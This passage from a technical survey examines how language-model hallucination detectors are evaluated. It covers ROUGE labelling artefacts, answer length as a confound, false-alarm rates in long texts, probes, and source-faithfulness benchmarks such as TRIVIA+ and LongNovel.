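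RAGTruth is a better test because its errors are natural, but the PARALLAX results on it are hard to interpret. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and that none was significantly better than chance. But their table lists 0.39 for a probe called PRISM and 0.78 for activation variance, a method that samples ten answers and trains a classifier on how much the hidden states vary. A score of 0.78 on 500 answers is far above chance, so either the table contains an error or the paper is wrong to conclude that no method works on RAGTruth. All of these scores come from a single model.

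Llama 3.3 did not write the RAGTruth answers. Niu and colleagues collected them from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models, none of which is among the twelve in PARALLAX. The researchers may have recorded Llama 3.3's activations while it processed the original answers. In that case, its probabilities and hidden states reflect how it processed another model's text and are a poor guide to the original model's uncertainty. Or Llama 3.3 may have generated new answers, as the description of free generation suggests. The human labels would then belong to different answers from the ones being tested, and even an excellent detector would score close to 0.5.

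Other work on RAGTruth shows that its errors can be detected. Niu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to read the source and the response together and copy out the unsupported passages. On held-out test responses, it flagged 80.7% of the responses that contained a hallucination, and 76.9% of its flags were right (F1 78.7%). GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to do the same task without training, flagged 97.9%, but only 46.9% of its flags were right (F1 63.4%). The much smaller LettuceDetect did about as well as the trained Llama model.

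Some of that 78.7% may come from recognising the type of task, since descriptions of businesses contain far more errors than the other responses. But the trained model also reached an F1 of 68.2% on question answering alone. In that part of RAGTruth, 29% of answers contain errors, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 45%. The model had therefore learned to find at least some of the errors within a single task.

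Reporting accuracy can also make detectors look better than they are on RAGTruth. Of the 900 RAGTruth answers in HaluBench, 160 are hallucinated, so a detector that never flagged anything would be 82.2% accurate. Ravi and colleagues report 84.3% accuracy for GPT-4o as a judge on these answers.

### Labels made by counting shared words

To calculate an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many studies automatically compare each answer with a reference, often using ROUGE-L, a measure designed for judging summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. Precision is that sequence's share of the answer, recall is its share of the reference, and the score is the F1 of the two. Studies often count an answer as hallucinated if it scores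 below 0.3.

One example from Janiak and colleagues asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model answered that the book "was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". The full answer has twelve words and shares one with the reference, so its precision is 1/12 and its recall is 1. The F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, so ROUGE-L labels this correct answer a hallucination.

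The same thing happens to any correct answer that is long enough. If an answer of n words contains the whole of a k-word reference, its score is

F1 = 2k / (n + k).

The ROUGE F1 score of an answer that contains the whole reference falls below 0.3 once the answer reaches six words for a one-word reference, or twelve for a two-word reference. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that most references in the question-answering datasets they examined have only one or two words. A ROUGE label there can depend more on whether the model answered in a full sentence than on whether it was right.

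ROUGE-L can also count a wrong answer as correct. In an example from Janiak and colleagues, a model was asked how many episodes a television season had. It answered "23 episodes", and the reference answer was "24 episodes". Half of the words match, so the score is 0.5 and the answer counts as correct.

Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE with human judgement on 200 answers that Mistral 7B wrote to real Google searches from the NQ-Open dataset. Three people assessed each answer, and GPT-4o mini, acting as an LLM judge, compared each one with the reference answer. The paper's reported rates correspond to 70 hallucinated answers and 130 correct ones. ROUGE and the judge each caught 67 of the 70 hallucinated answers, but ROUGE also flagged 100 of the correct ones, while the judge flagged 24. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with people was 0.72 and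 ROUGE's was 0.14.

These error rates are higher than they would be in a random sample, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The two must have agreed on some of the 200 answers, although an appendix suggests they disagreed on all of them, because both caught nearly all the hallucinations. The problem is still large across the whole dataset. Without example answers, Mistral answered 7.8% of the NQ-Open questions correctly according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge, so the two methods must have labelled at least 31% of the answers differently.

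*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, by Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), supports the comparison with human judgement. Four people labelled each of 450 answers, and LLM judges agreed with them more closely than most measures based on shared words or embeddings did.

Janiak and colleagues then scored the same detectors with both sets of labels. The table gives average AUROC over three question-answering datasets, with no example answers in the prompt. Eigenscore measures how spread out the hidden states of several sampled answers are, and the last row uses only the answer's length.

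| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE labels | Llama 3.1 8B, judge labels | Mistral 7B, ROUGE labels | Mistral 7B, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Among established detectors, perplexity dropped the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 with Mistral on NQ-Open. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop because they divide the difference by the lower score. Divided by the original score, the drop is 31%. Both percentages understate the loss, because guessing scores 0.5 and perplexity lost about three quarters of its lead over guessing.

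Other scores barely changed, and some rose, such as perplexity with Llama on TriviaQA, which went from 0.733 to 0.789. ROUGE labels distorted scores less when the models gave shorter answers. With five example answers in the prompt, perplexity with Llama averaged 0.78 under both kinds of label, although with Mistral it still fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

Semantic entropy had the highest average of the four under the judge's labels for both models. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.79, which did not depend on ROUGE either, since GPT-4 labelled their answers. Janiak and colleagues used different models and obtained 0.71 and 0.76, or 0.73 and 0.77 with example answers. These scores are somewhat lower than 0.79 but clearly better than guessing.

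The judge's labels also have faults. Janiak and colleagues count a refusal as a hallucination, although a model that declines to answer has made no false statement. Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 questions from the SQuAD dataset when it had example answers to follow, so part of a detector's score there reflects how well it recognises refusals. Santilli and colleagues warn that a detector may gain an unfair advantage if it uses the same language model as the judge, because the two are likely to make the same mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues used different models for grouping and labelling, which reduces this risk but may not remove it, since both came from OpenAI.

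### Answer length as a rival detector

Under ROUGE labels, answer length had the highest average AUROC in the table for both models. With Mistral on NQ-Open, its AUROC fell from 0.934 under ROUGE labels to 0.634 under the judge's labels.

Random labelling errors could not have produced the higher score. If half of the answers are wrong and a share p of the labels is flipped at random, the formula derived by Ielanskyi and colleagues gives

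measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

With 10% of the labels flipped at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.79 would score 0.73, because random errors pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5. Labelling errors raise the AUROC only when they tend to match the detector's own errors. ROUGE tends to label long answers as wrong whether or not they are, which raises the AUROC of any detector that gives long answers high hallucination scores. Santilli and colleagues prove that a bias shared by the detector and the labels distorts AUROC in this way, and the bias can involve something other than length.

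Several detectors' scores are closely related to answer length. Janiak and colleagues found that Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, while semantic entropy's was 0.44 and 0.63. They also repeated the text of Mistral's answers without changing any facts, and after four repetitions the measured AUROC on NQ-Open under ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

The choice of labelling method can also change which detector appears best. Perplexity ranked among the top three detectors in 12.5% of tests when Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged over several LLM judges, but in 44% when they picked the most favourable labelling method for each detector. Answer length, used as a detector, rose from 31% to 56%. Relying on a single LLM judge also adds enough random variation to matter, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04 in the measured score. They found that averaging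 over four judges roughly halves that deviation.

Answer length does help somewhat in predicting errors. With example answers in the prompt and labels from the judge, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, scored 0.773 and 0.732 on the same questions. The gap for Mistral is smaller than the variation a single judge can introduce, so it is hard to say that the grouping was worth the effort on these questions. Length did worse in Santilli and colleagues' comparison, where it ranked last among the methods under labels from LLM judges.

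One experiment suggests that answer length would be much less useful for detecting hallucinations in document work. Janiak and colleagues asked a model the same questions with prompts that requested answers of different lengths. When the prompt asked for the briefest possible answer, 70% of the answers were correct, and wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as right ones. When it asked for a detailed answer, accuracy fell to 60%, but right and wrong answers had almost exactly the same average length. The length of a discharge summary or a legal memo depends largely on the template and the amount of material to cover. A detector whose score mostly follows length could therefore pass a fair test on short questions, with accurate labels, and still be poor at detecting errors in a document.

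## What happens when the answer is long?

Uncertainty scores become much less accurate when answers are long, while probes trained on long text lose less accuracy. In one direct comparison, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia questions but only 0.60 to 0.71 on individual facts in long answers. The best probe scored 0.98 on trivia and about 0.90 on long answers. Even an accurate detector is likely to raise more false alarms on a longer answer, because it can wrongly flag each additional correct claim.

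### One score for a mixed text

A long answer often mixes true and false claims, whereas a short one is usually either right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 claims and found 45 of them false. The biographies averaged 442 characters and about seven claims, roughly two of them false. If the errors fell at random, about 92% of the biographies would contain at least one, so a detector could flag every biography and usually be right without identifying which claims were false.

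A detector that averages claim scores can miss a single error in a long answer. Suppose correct claims score 0.1 and a wrong dose scores 0.9. In a summary with 50 claims, the wrong dose raises the average from 0.10 to about 0.12, a difference that ordinary variation between summaries could easily hide.

Semantic entropy also works poorly on long answers because two long texts rarely entail each other in full. Suppose two accurate summaries of the same file each have 20 details, and each detail in one has a 90% chance of appearing in the other. The chance that the second summary contains all 20 details of the first is only 12%, and the two are grouped together only if the first also contains everything in the second. Most of ten sampled summaries would therefore form their own groups, and the entropy would be close to its maximum of 2.30 whether or not any summary contained an error.

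Sampling one sentence at a time doesn't work well either. Farquhar and colleagues found that a new version of a sentence often covered a different aspect of the person's life, such as family instead of profession. The entropy then measures variation in the order of the facts, which has little to do with whether they are true.

### One claim at a time

Farquhar and colleagues instead turn each claim into questions. A language model first splits the text into claims. For each claim, it then writes six questions that the claim could answer, in two batches of three. For the claim that a woman was born in Leeds, one question might be "Where was she born?" The original model sees the text up to that point and answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.

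The program adds the original claim to the three new answers and calculates the semantic entropy of the four. If all four give Leeds, the entropy is 0. If one new answer gives Leeds and the others give York and Hull, it is 1.04. The claim's score is the average entropy over its six questions.

This version also uses a looser rule, which groups two answers together if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this rule, "1 October 1998" and "1998" would count as the same answer, which they did not in the short-answer experiments.

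Farquhar and colleagues report that most of the method's errors come from the step that generates questions, and that some questions miss obvious aspects of the claim. GPT-4 also sometimes declined to answer. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers gave that question the highest possible uncertainty.

On the 150 biographical claims, the method had a higher AUROC than two simpler methods that asked GPT-4 whether a claim was true. But the test was small, and with only 45 false claims, an AUROC of around 0.75 would have a margin of error of about 0.09. The biographies were also only a paragraph long, and GPT-4 wrote them from memory.

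Checking one claim takes two prompts to generate questions and 18 to answer them. A two-page summary with 190 claims would need 3,800 prompts, plus up to 13,680 entailment judgements by a smaller model. In document work, each of the 3,420 answer prompts would probably have to include the source.

### How false alarms add up

Scoring each claim separately shows the reader where to look, but it also multiplies the opportunities for error. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a correct claim with probability a. It passes the claim with probability 1 − a, and it passes n independent correct claims with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. The probability that it raises at least one false alarm in a wholly correct text is therefore

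P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

| False positive rate per claim | 1 claim | 10 claims | 50 claims | 190 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | almost 100% |

With a false positive rate of 2%, which would be very good for any of the detectors described so far, 64% of correct texts with 50 claims would get at least one flag. To keep that figure at 5%, the detector could flag only about one correct claim in 1,000.

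A flag somewhere in the text is then only weak evidence that the text contains an error. Suppose the same detector finds 70% of false claims, and one of the 50 claims is false. It would flag at least one claim in 89% of such texts, compared with 64% of texts that are entirely correct. In many of the texts with a false claim, it would flag only correct claims, and a reader who checked those flags might wrongly conclude that the whole text was correct.

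The formula treats claims as independent, which they are not in a real document. If the 50 claims came in ten groups of five, and the detector always flagged all or none of a group, the chance of at least one false flag would be 18% instead of 64%. Differences between documents also lower this chance. If the detector made no false flags in half of the texts and wrongly flagged 4% of correct claims in the other half, about 44% of correct texts would get a flag. In both cases there would still be an average of one false flag per text, so someone would have just as many flags to check, but in fewer documents.

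### Claims that depend on one another

One error can also lead to another. *FactSelfCheck* (2025), a paper on checking the consistency of individual facts, notes that whether a sentence is factual can depend on the sentences before it. If a summary gives the wrong diagnosis in its first paragraph, a later explanation of why the patient received a drug may also be wrong. A reader who finds one of these errors will probably find the other. A sampling method may miss the second, because the wrong diagnosis is in the model's context whenever it answers a question about the later paragraph, so its answers may all agree with the mistake.

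Splitting a text into claims can also discard the connections between them that a detector needs. *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* argues that methods that do this have trouble matching facts between samples and ignore how the facts depend on each other. It proposes comparing the facts as a connected graph.

*Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces LHD, a benchmark that tests detectors on connected facts. A language model wrote its Wikipedia-style articles, which cover 300 subjects and average 644 tokens. Human annotators labelled each sentence, and their agreement was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

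The prompts for LHD asked for articles in which facts depend on others far away in the text. The resulting articles scored 29.4 on a measure of this long-range dependence. Texts of 587 tokens scored 7.5 when the prompt set only a minimum length, and texts of 226 tokens scored 10.4 when the prompt gave instructions about structure but not length. A benchmark can therefore contain long texts that are little more than a series of separate short facts.

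Li, Chen and colleagues also built a detector that links facts through the people, places and dates they share, then compares this graph with graphs of five other samples. They report that it did better than semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and the earlier graph method on both sentences and whole articles. The detector flags an article if any sentence looks inconsistent, so it too is more likely to wrongly flag longer articles. LHD has no source documents, and benchmarks with long ones are scarce, partly because, as Chen and colleagues note, length makes human annotation harder.

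### Short and long answers compared directly

Obeso and colleagues tested the same detectors on short and long answers. For the long answers, they used the 2,280 prompts in an existing dataset, LongFact, and wrote about ten times as many new prompts on specialist topics, biographies, research with citations and landmark American court cases. The prompts were written to get as many names, dates, numbers and other details as possible from the model.

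The detectors scored names, dates, citations and similar items, which Obeso and colleagues call entities. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet identified and labelled the entities, and those it could not verify counted as hallucinated. Half of the labelled passages were no longer than five tokens. The models had no source document, so the labels concern factuality.

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the probes gave similar results on three models from other families. The linear probe is the simple one described earlier. The LoRA probe adds small trainable adjustments to the model's own layers, which makes it more accurate but can change what the model writes. Both probes were trained on a mixture of long answers and trivia answers.

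The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B on 1,000 LongFact test prompts, 1,000 TriviaQA test questions, and 1,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health questions from the public and from professionals. The probes were not trained on any of the HealthBench prompts. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the recall when the detector wrongly flags 10% of correct items.

| Detector | TriviaQA (short) | LongFact (long) | HealthBench (long) |
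|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.81 / 50% | 0.71 / 30% | 0.64 / 24% |
| Token entropy | 0.84 / 55% | 0.71 / 30% | 0.65 / 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 / 55% | 0.71 / 39% | 0.60 / 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.95 / 86% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.87 / 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.98 / 95% | 0.90 / 72% | 0.91 / 71% |

Semantic entropy's score fell more steeply for the smaller model, from 0.91 on TriviaQA to 0.72 on LongFact and 0.65 on HealthBench. The probes did about as well on the unfamiliar medical prompts as on LongFact, so they had learned more than the topics in their training data.

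Detectors do better on short answers than on long ones partly because the short-answer test was easier. Obeso and colleagues kept only the TriviaQA questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. This removed the questions that the model sometimes got right, which are probably the hardest to classify.

Obeso and colleagues also computed semantic entropy differently in the long test. They cut the text just before each entity and had the model continue it ten times, rather than turning claims into questions. Many different continuations can be true, especially in health advice, where a sentence about treatment might name any of several suitable drugs. The scores of 0.71 and 0.60 therefore don't show how well the question-based method would have done.

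Asking the model whether it had hallucinated was no better. Obeso and colleagues prompted both Llama models to judge sentences they had written. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models for this task helped only slightly.

Labels for trivia are much cheaper to collect than labels for long text, but they are a poor substitute when a probe has to work on long answers. In a separate experiment with linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained only on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on LongFact, even with more training examples. The gap was smaller in the other direction, with the LongFact probes coming within 0.05 of the TriviaQA probes on TriviaQA.

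### What a recall of 70% means

Even the LoRA probe misses almost three in ten hallucinated entities in long text when set to wrongly flag 10% of correct ones. At that setting, a text with 50 correct entities would get five false flags on average. The share of flags that are right would depend on how common hallucinations are. Obeso and colleagues think the probes are not yet reliable enough for high-stakes use.

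Another experiment stopped the model as soon as any token scored above a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this reduced Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers from 55% of questions to about 10%, but it also reduced right answers from 21% to 10%. A two-page summary has more than a thousand tokens, and under the same rule any one of them could stop the text.

The labels also contain errors. Obeso and colleagues had a language model insert 904 errors into 100 texts based on Wikipedia, then labelled the texts using their usual process. The process caught 729 of the errors, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly labelled 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. It missed the other 175 errors because it never marked them as entities. The detector tests count only marked entities, so the detection recall of about 70% does not account for errors like these.

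Labeling errors should also limit the measured AUROC. If 30 of every 100 entities are false, the process would also label about 11 of the 70 true ones as hallucinated. A perfect detector would rank those 11 no higher than the other true entities, so its measured AUROC would be about 0.87. The best probe scored higher, at 0.90, possibly because the labels are more accurate on ordinary model output than on the test passages, because more than 30% of the entities are false, or because the probe partly learned to reproduce Claude's mistakes.

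The LoRA probe is more accurate, but it can make the model's text worse. With the default settings for Llama 3.1 8B, an LLM judge preferred the adjusted model's answers to the original's in only 34% of comparisons. A stronger penalty for changing the model's output raised that share to 53% and lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

A more complex probe has not clearly improved recall. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network on the same kind of labels with Qwen 2.5 7B. On LongFact, the network had a higher AUROC than a linear probe (0.95 versus 0.90), but its recall at a 10% false positive rate was almost the same (70% versus 69%). These results are somewhat uncertain because the paper's accuracy figures are identical to its AUROC figures, which suggests a mistake in the table.

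Entity labels also cover only some of the errors in a document. A sentence can name a real senator and a real treaty but be wrong about what the senator did. The labelling process sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues did not design it for these errors or for statements that contradict a source document.

### Scores that depend on the final answer

Semantic entropy did better on maths solutions, which are also long. Obeso and colleagues tested the detectors on 500 competition problems, where the model writes out a solution but only the final answer counts. Calculated from the final answers alone, semantic entropy scored 0.79 for the larger Llama model and 0.85 for the smaller one. The number of separate claims to judge seems to matter more than the number of words.

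But a good score on such problems doesn't mean the detector has assessed the reasoning. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by changing models' step-by-step solutions in two ways. FORCE replaces every final answer with the correct one, in a standard format, and leaves the reasoning as it was. REMOVE deletes the lines that announce the answer. Each solution keeps its original label, so one that reached a wrong answer still counts as wrong. A detector that assesses the reasoning should still be able to tell correct solutions from wrong ones after either change.

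They applied both tests to seven existing detectors, using ten solutions per problem from each of five models. The problems covered maths, graduate-level science, causal claims and tracking objects as people swap them. Several detectors gave very different results under the two tests. On the object-tracking problems with Gemma 3 27B, RACE, which is supposed to account for the reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.55 under REMOVE and 0.76 under FORCE. On the science questions with the same model, it scored 0.59 under REMOVE and 0.24 under FORCE, which means it usually rated correct solutions as more suspicious than wrong ones under FORCE.

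A version of semantic entropy that compares only final answers scored exactly 0.50 on the maths problems under FORCE for all five models. Any such detector would, because FORCE makes all the final answers the same. Under REMOVE, the same detector reached 0.77 and 0.80 with two of the models, perhaps because the result often still appears in the last step of the working. The detector can be useful for predicting whether an answer is right, but it doesn't measure whether the steps are sound.

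Zollicoffer and colleagues also propose their own detector, TRACT, which uses features of the wording such as question marks, hedging words, the length of each step and the vocabulary that the samples share. In most cases its results barely changed between the two tests, largely because it is designed to discard the lines announcing the answer before it calculates anything. Its AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.84 depending on the model and the problems. Some of these features would be hard to use in professional documents, because words like "might" and "although", which may indicate a problem in a maths solution, are common in careful legal memos.

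A memo that ends with a recommendation could pose the same problem as a maths solution. If every sample recommends settling the case, a detector that mainly compares conclusions would give the memo a low score, even if the analysis cited a deadline that doesn't exist. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested only problems with a fixed answer, and they say open-ended text would need different tests.

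## What changes when the answer must match a source document?

When an answer has to match a source, the detector must judge whether the source supports each statement, and the model's confidence is a poor guide to that. Detectors that read the source do better, but their best scores come from tests on injected errors. One fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.996 on injected errors and about 0.67 on natural ones. LLM judges hold up better on natural errors and longer sources, though many flag too many correct answers. On one test set, GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, flagged 94% of the hallucinated answers but also 29% of the correct ones.

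### True but not in the source

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about a free trial of a paid service. The source gives the length of the trial, 14 days, and the rules for extending it. The answer adds that the trial includes priority email support, which the source does not mention. If this is true and the model learned it in training, the model would probably repeat it in every sample with high token probabilities, and semantic entropy would be close to zero. The statement would still be unfaithful to the source. Yu and colleagues use this strict standard because such details differ between plans and change over time, so the source is a safer record than the model's memory.

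An uncertainty score can also be high for a statement that the source document supports. If a patient's file records an unusual dose, a model may split its probability between that dose and the usual one, even when it copies the file correctly.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compare a faithfulness rule with a factual rule for labelling short answers. If a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks, it counts as a hallucination only under the faithfulness rule.

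An LLM judge's prompt determines which rule it applies. Valjakka and colleagues labelled 900 short answers for factual correctness and compared these labels with the verdicts of seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge agreed better with the human labels when its prompt gave the factual rule, because the faithfulness rule made it flag too many answers. Document work usually needs the faithfulness rule, though, and a judge prompted to check for truth might well pass the sentence about email support.

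Some detectors try to measure how much the model relied on the source. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, calculate two quantities for every token. For the first, they run the model with the retrieved document and again with random documents, and measure how far the probabilities for the next token move. A large shift suggests that the model was using the document. For the second, they extract a provisional prediction from each of the model's layers. If the final choice of token emerges only in the late layers, they take this as a sign that the model was adding knowledge of its own. The token's score is

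H = λ × I − (1 − λ) × E,

where E is the use of the source, I is the use of internal knowledge and λ sets their relative weight. The answer's score is the average over its tokens.

Yeh and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.9 on the HalluRAG dataset, using four open models. Their method assumes that the retrieved document is relevant and contains enough correct information to answer the question. It also measures reliance on the source rather than accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RAGTruth example in which the source reports the deaths of three alleged attackers and the summary gives four. A model that misreads a number is still using the document, so E could be high for a wrong token.

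### Injected and natural errors

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, built a dataset called TRIVIA+ to test detectors on natural errors in answers based on longer sources. They took questions and reference passages from five existing datasets, covering trivia, web searches, Wikipedia, COVID-19 and reasoning about paragraphs. Three models answered the questions: Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model from 2024. To find more errors for the same annotation effort, they kept only questions where the commercial model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference answer. ROUGE also gives long correct answers low scores, so some of those passed the filter. Of the final 3,224 answers, 35% were unfaithful.

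Eighteen trained annotators labeled the answers sentence by sentence. Each sentence received two to six labels, and an answer was counted as unfaithful if any sentence in it was. The task was hard for people too. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and agreement among three independent labels was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The table compares three detectors on TRIVIA+ and three older datasets. The fine-tuned detector is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which Chen and colleagues trained separately for each dataset. The judge is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a detailed prompt, and SelfCheckGPT uses the same model with three samples. Because F1 depends on the prevalence of hallucinations, p, the table also includes a detector that flags everything. Its recall is 1 and its precision is p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p).

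| Dataset | Errors | Prevalence | Flag everything | Fine-tuned | LLM judge | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (questions) | injected | 50% | 0.67 | 0.996 | 0.825 | 0.869 |
| RAGTruth (questions) | natural | 18% | 0.30 | 0.671 | 0.617 | 0.346 |
| Dolly | natural | 45% | 0.62 | – | 0.651 | 0.667 |
| TRIVIA+ | natural | 35% | 0.52 | 0.663 | 0.694 | 0.675 |

(The prevalence in RAGTruth's question-answering part is 29% overall. The 18% for the test answers follows from the detectors' reported accuracy, precision and recall.)

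The fine-tuned model did much worse on natural errors. Its scores of 0.671 and 0.663 are close, but it beat the score from flagging everything by 0.37 on RAGTruth and by only 0.14 on TRIVIA+. Its AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence, was 0.999 on HaluEval, 0.87 on RAGTruth and 0.78 on TRIVIA+.

On RAGTruth and Dolly, SelfCheckGPT did barely better than flagging every answer. Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model that gave the highest F1 on the test answers, so both detectors' scores are optimistic. Neither could have scored lower than flagging every answer, because one possible threshold does exactly that.

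The judge had no training examples and still got the highest F1 of the three on TRIVIA+. It flagged 82% of the unfaithful answers, and 60% of the answers it flagged were unfaithful. Its accuracy was 75%, close to a single trained annotator's 77%, although the two figures come from different sets of answers.

Source checks that use less compute can fail completely when the errors are plausible. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) combined three scores: the similarity between embeddings of the answer and the closest source sentence, an entailment model's score, and the share of the answer's words that are missing from the source. He then used conformal prediction, which takes known hallucinations and sets a threshold that should catch 95% of new ones. On questions from Natural Questions, where he made false answers by swapping in answers from other documents, the combined score caught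 96% of them without flagging any correct answers. On HaluEval, where the false answers are plausible, it flagged every correct answer.

The entailment model had an AUROC of 0.81 on HaluEval. But it gave some false answers almost perfect scores, so to catch 95% of the false answers, the detector had to flag every answer that scored below about 0.999, including nearly all the correct ones. A detector can therefore have a good AUROC even if it can catch some errors only by flagging almost everything.

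Sinha reports that an LLM judge wrongly flagged only 7% of the correct HaluEval answers, but this rate is not directly comparable with those of the other methods, which were required to reach 95% recall. The paper exists in two versions, one of which gives the judge's recall as 67%. The other, dated 18 December 2025, gives an F1 of 0.91, which would mean a recall of about 89% if half of the answers were hallucinated. Both are below 95%. The December version gives false positive rates for only two datasets, while the other version adds rates of 50% and 88% for two more. Sinha calls the judge GPT-4 in places, although the model was the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

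Sinha describes HaluEval's errors as real, but Chen and colleagues class them as injected because ChatGPT wrote them on request. His two main datasets therefore contrast crude injected errors with plausible injected ones. The fine-tuned Mistral model was also almost perfect on HaluEval. Similarity and entailment methods have difficulty detecting the dataset's false answers, but a model trained on other false answers from the same source detects them easily, perhaps because it learns ChatGPT's style.

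### Longer sources

Sources in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Chen and colleagues split their results by source length. The flag-everything scores here use the hallucination rate for each length group, which falls from 40% for the shortest sources to 28% for the longest.

| Source length (characters) | Flag everything | Fine-tuned | LLM judge | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
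| Under 1,000 | 0.571 | 0.725 | 0.712 | 0.739 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.536 | 0.702 | 0.722 | 0.732 |
| Over 5,000 | 0.435 | 0.504 | 0.621 | 0.508 |

All three detectors had lower F1 scores on the longest sources, but much of the drop is because hallucinations were less common in them. The judge's F1 lead over a baseline that flags everything grew from 0.14 to 0.19, while the fine-tuned model's lead shrank from 0.15 to 0.07 and SelfCheckGPT's from 0.17 to 0.07. The judge may therefore not have become any worse at the task, but the other two clearly did.

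The fine-tuned model was at a disadvantage because Chen and colleagues removed the longest 16% of its training examples to save memory. The test set is also small, with 645 answers. About 200 would have long sources, and about 55 of those 200 answers would be unfaithful. 5,000 characters is only about 800 words, less than two pages of a 40-page file.

Long sources were a bigger problem for ReDeEP, a detector that uses the internal states of a Llama 2 model. Its AUROC was about 0.73 on RAGTruth, across answers from all six models, and 0.60 on TRIVIA+. ReDeEP ran out of memory on a 95-gigabyte graphics processor for between 14% and 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers, so Chen and colleagues gave those answers a neutral score of 0.5.

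*LongNovel* (2026) tests detectors on much longer sources, with 16,000 to 100,000 tokens taken from Chinese and English books. Each of the 600 test items pairs a source with a summary, and half of the summaries are hallucinated. Some of the errors are natural, and others come from models instructed to alter human-written summaries. The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries flagged and the share of correct ones passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

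| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.420 | 0.310 |

Without fine-tuning, the small models did badly at every length. Scores far below 0.5 are possible because a missing or unusable verdict counts as wrong. Among the large models, only Claude's score fell much, and the 95% interval for its result at 100,000 tokens runs from 0.58 to 0.76, so part of that fall could be chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash did not get worse at all, so a long source alone is evidently not enough to make a strong judge fail.

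However, this task is coarser than checking a discharge summary. *LongNovel* rates each summary's consistency with the source and counts the upper half of the scale as correct, so a summary with one small error could be counted as correct. The fine-tuned Qwen model may also have done well partly because it was trained on the same kinds of injected errors that appear in the test. When its training data contained only the more natural errors, it scored 0.577 at 16,000 tokens.

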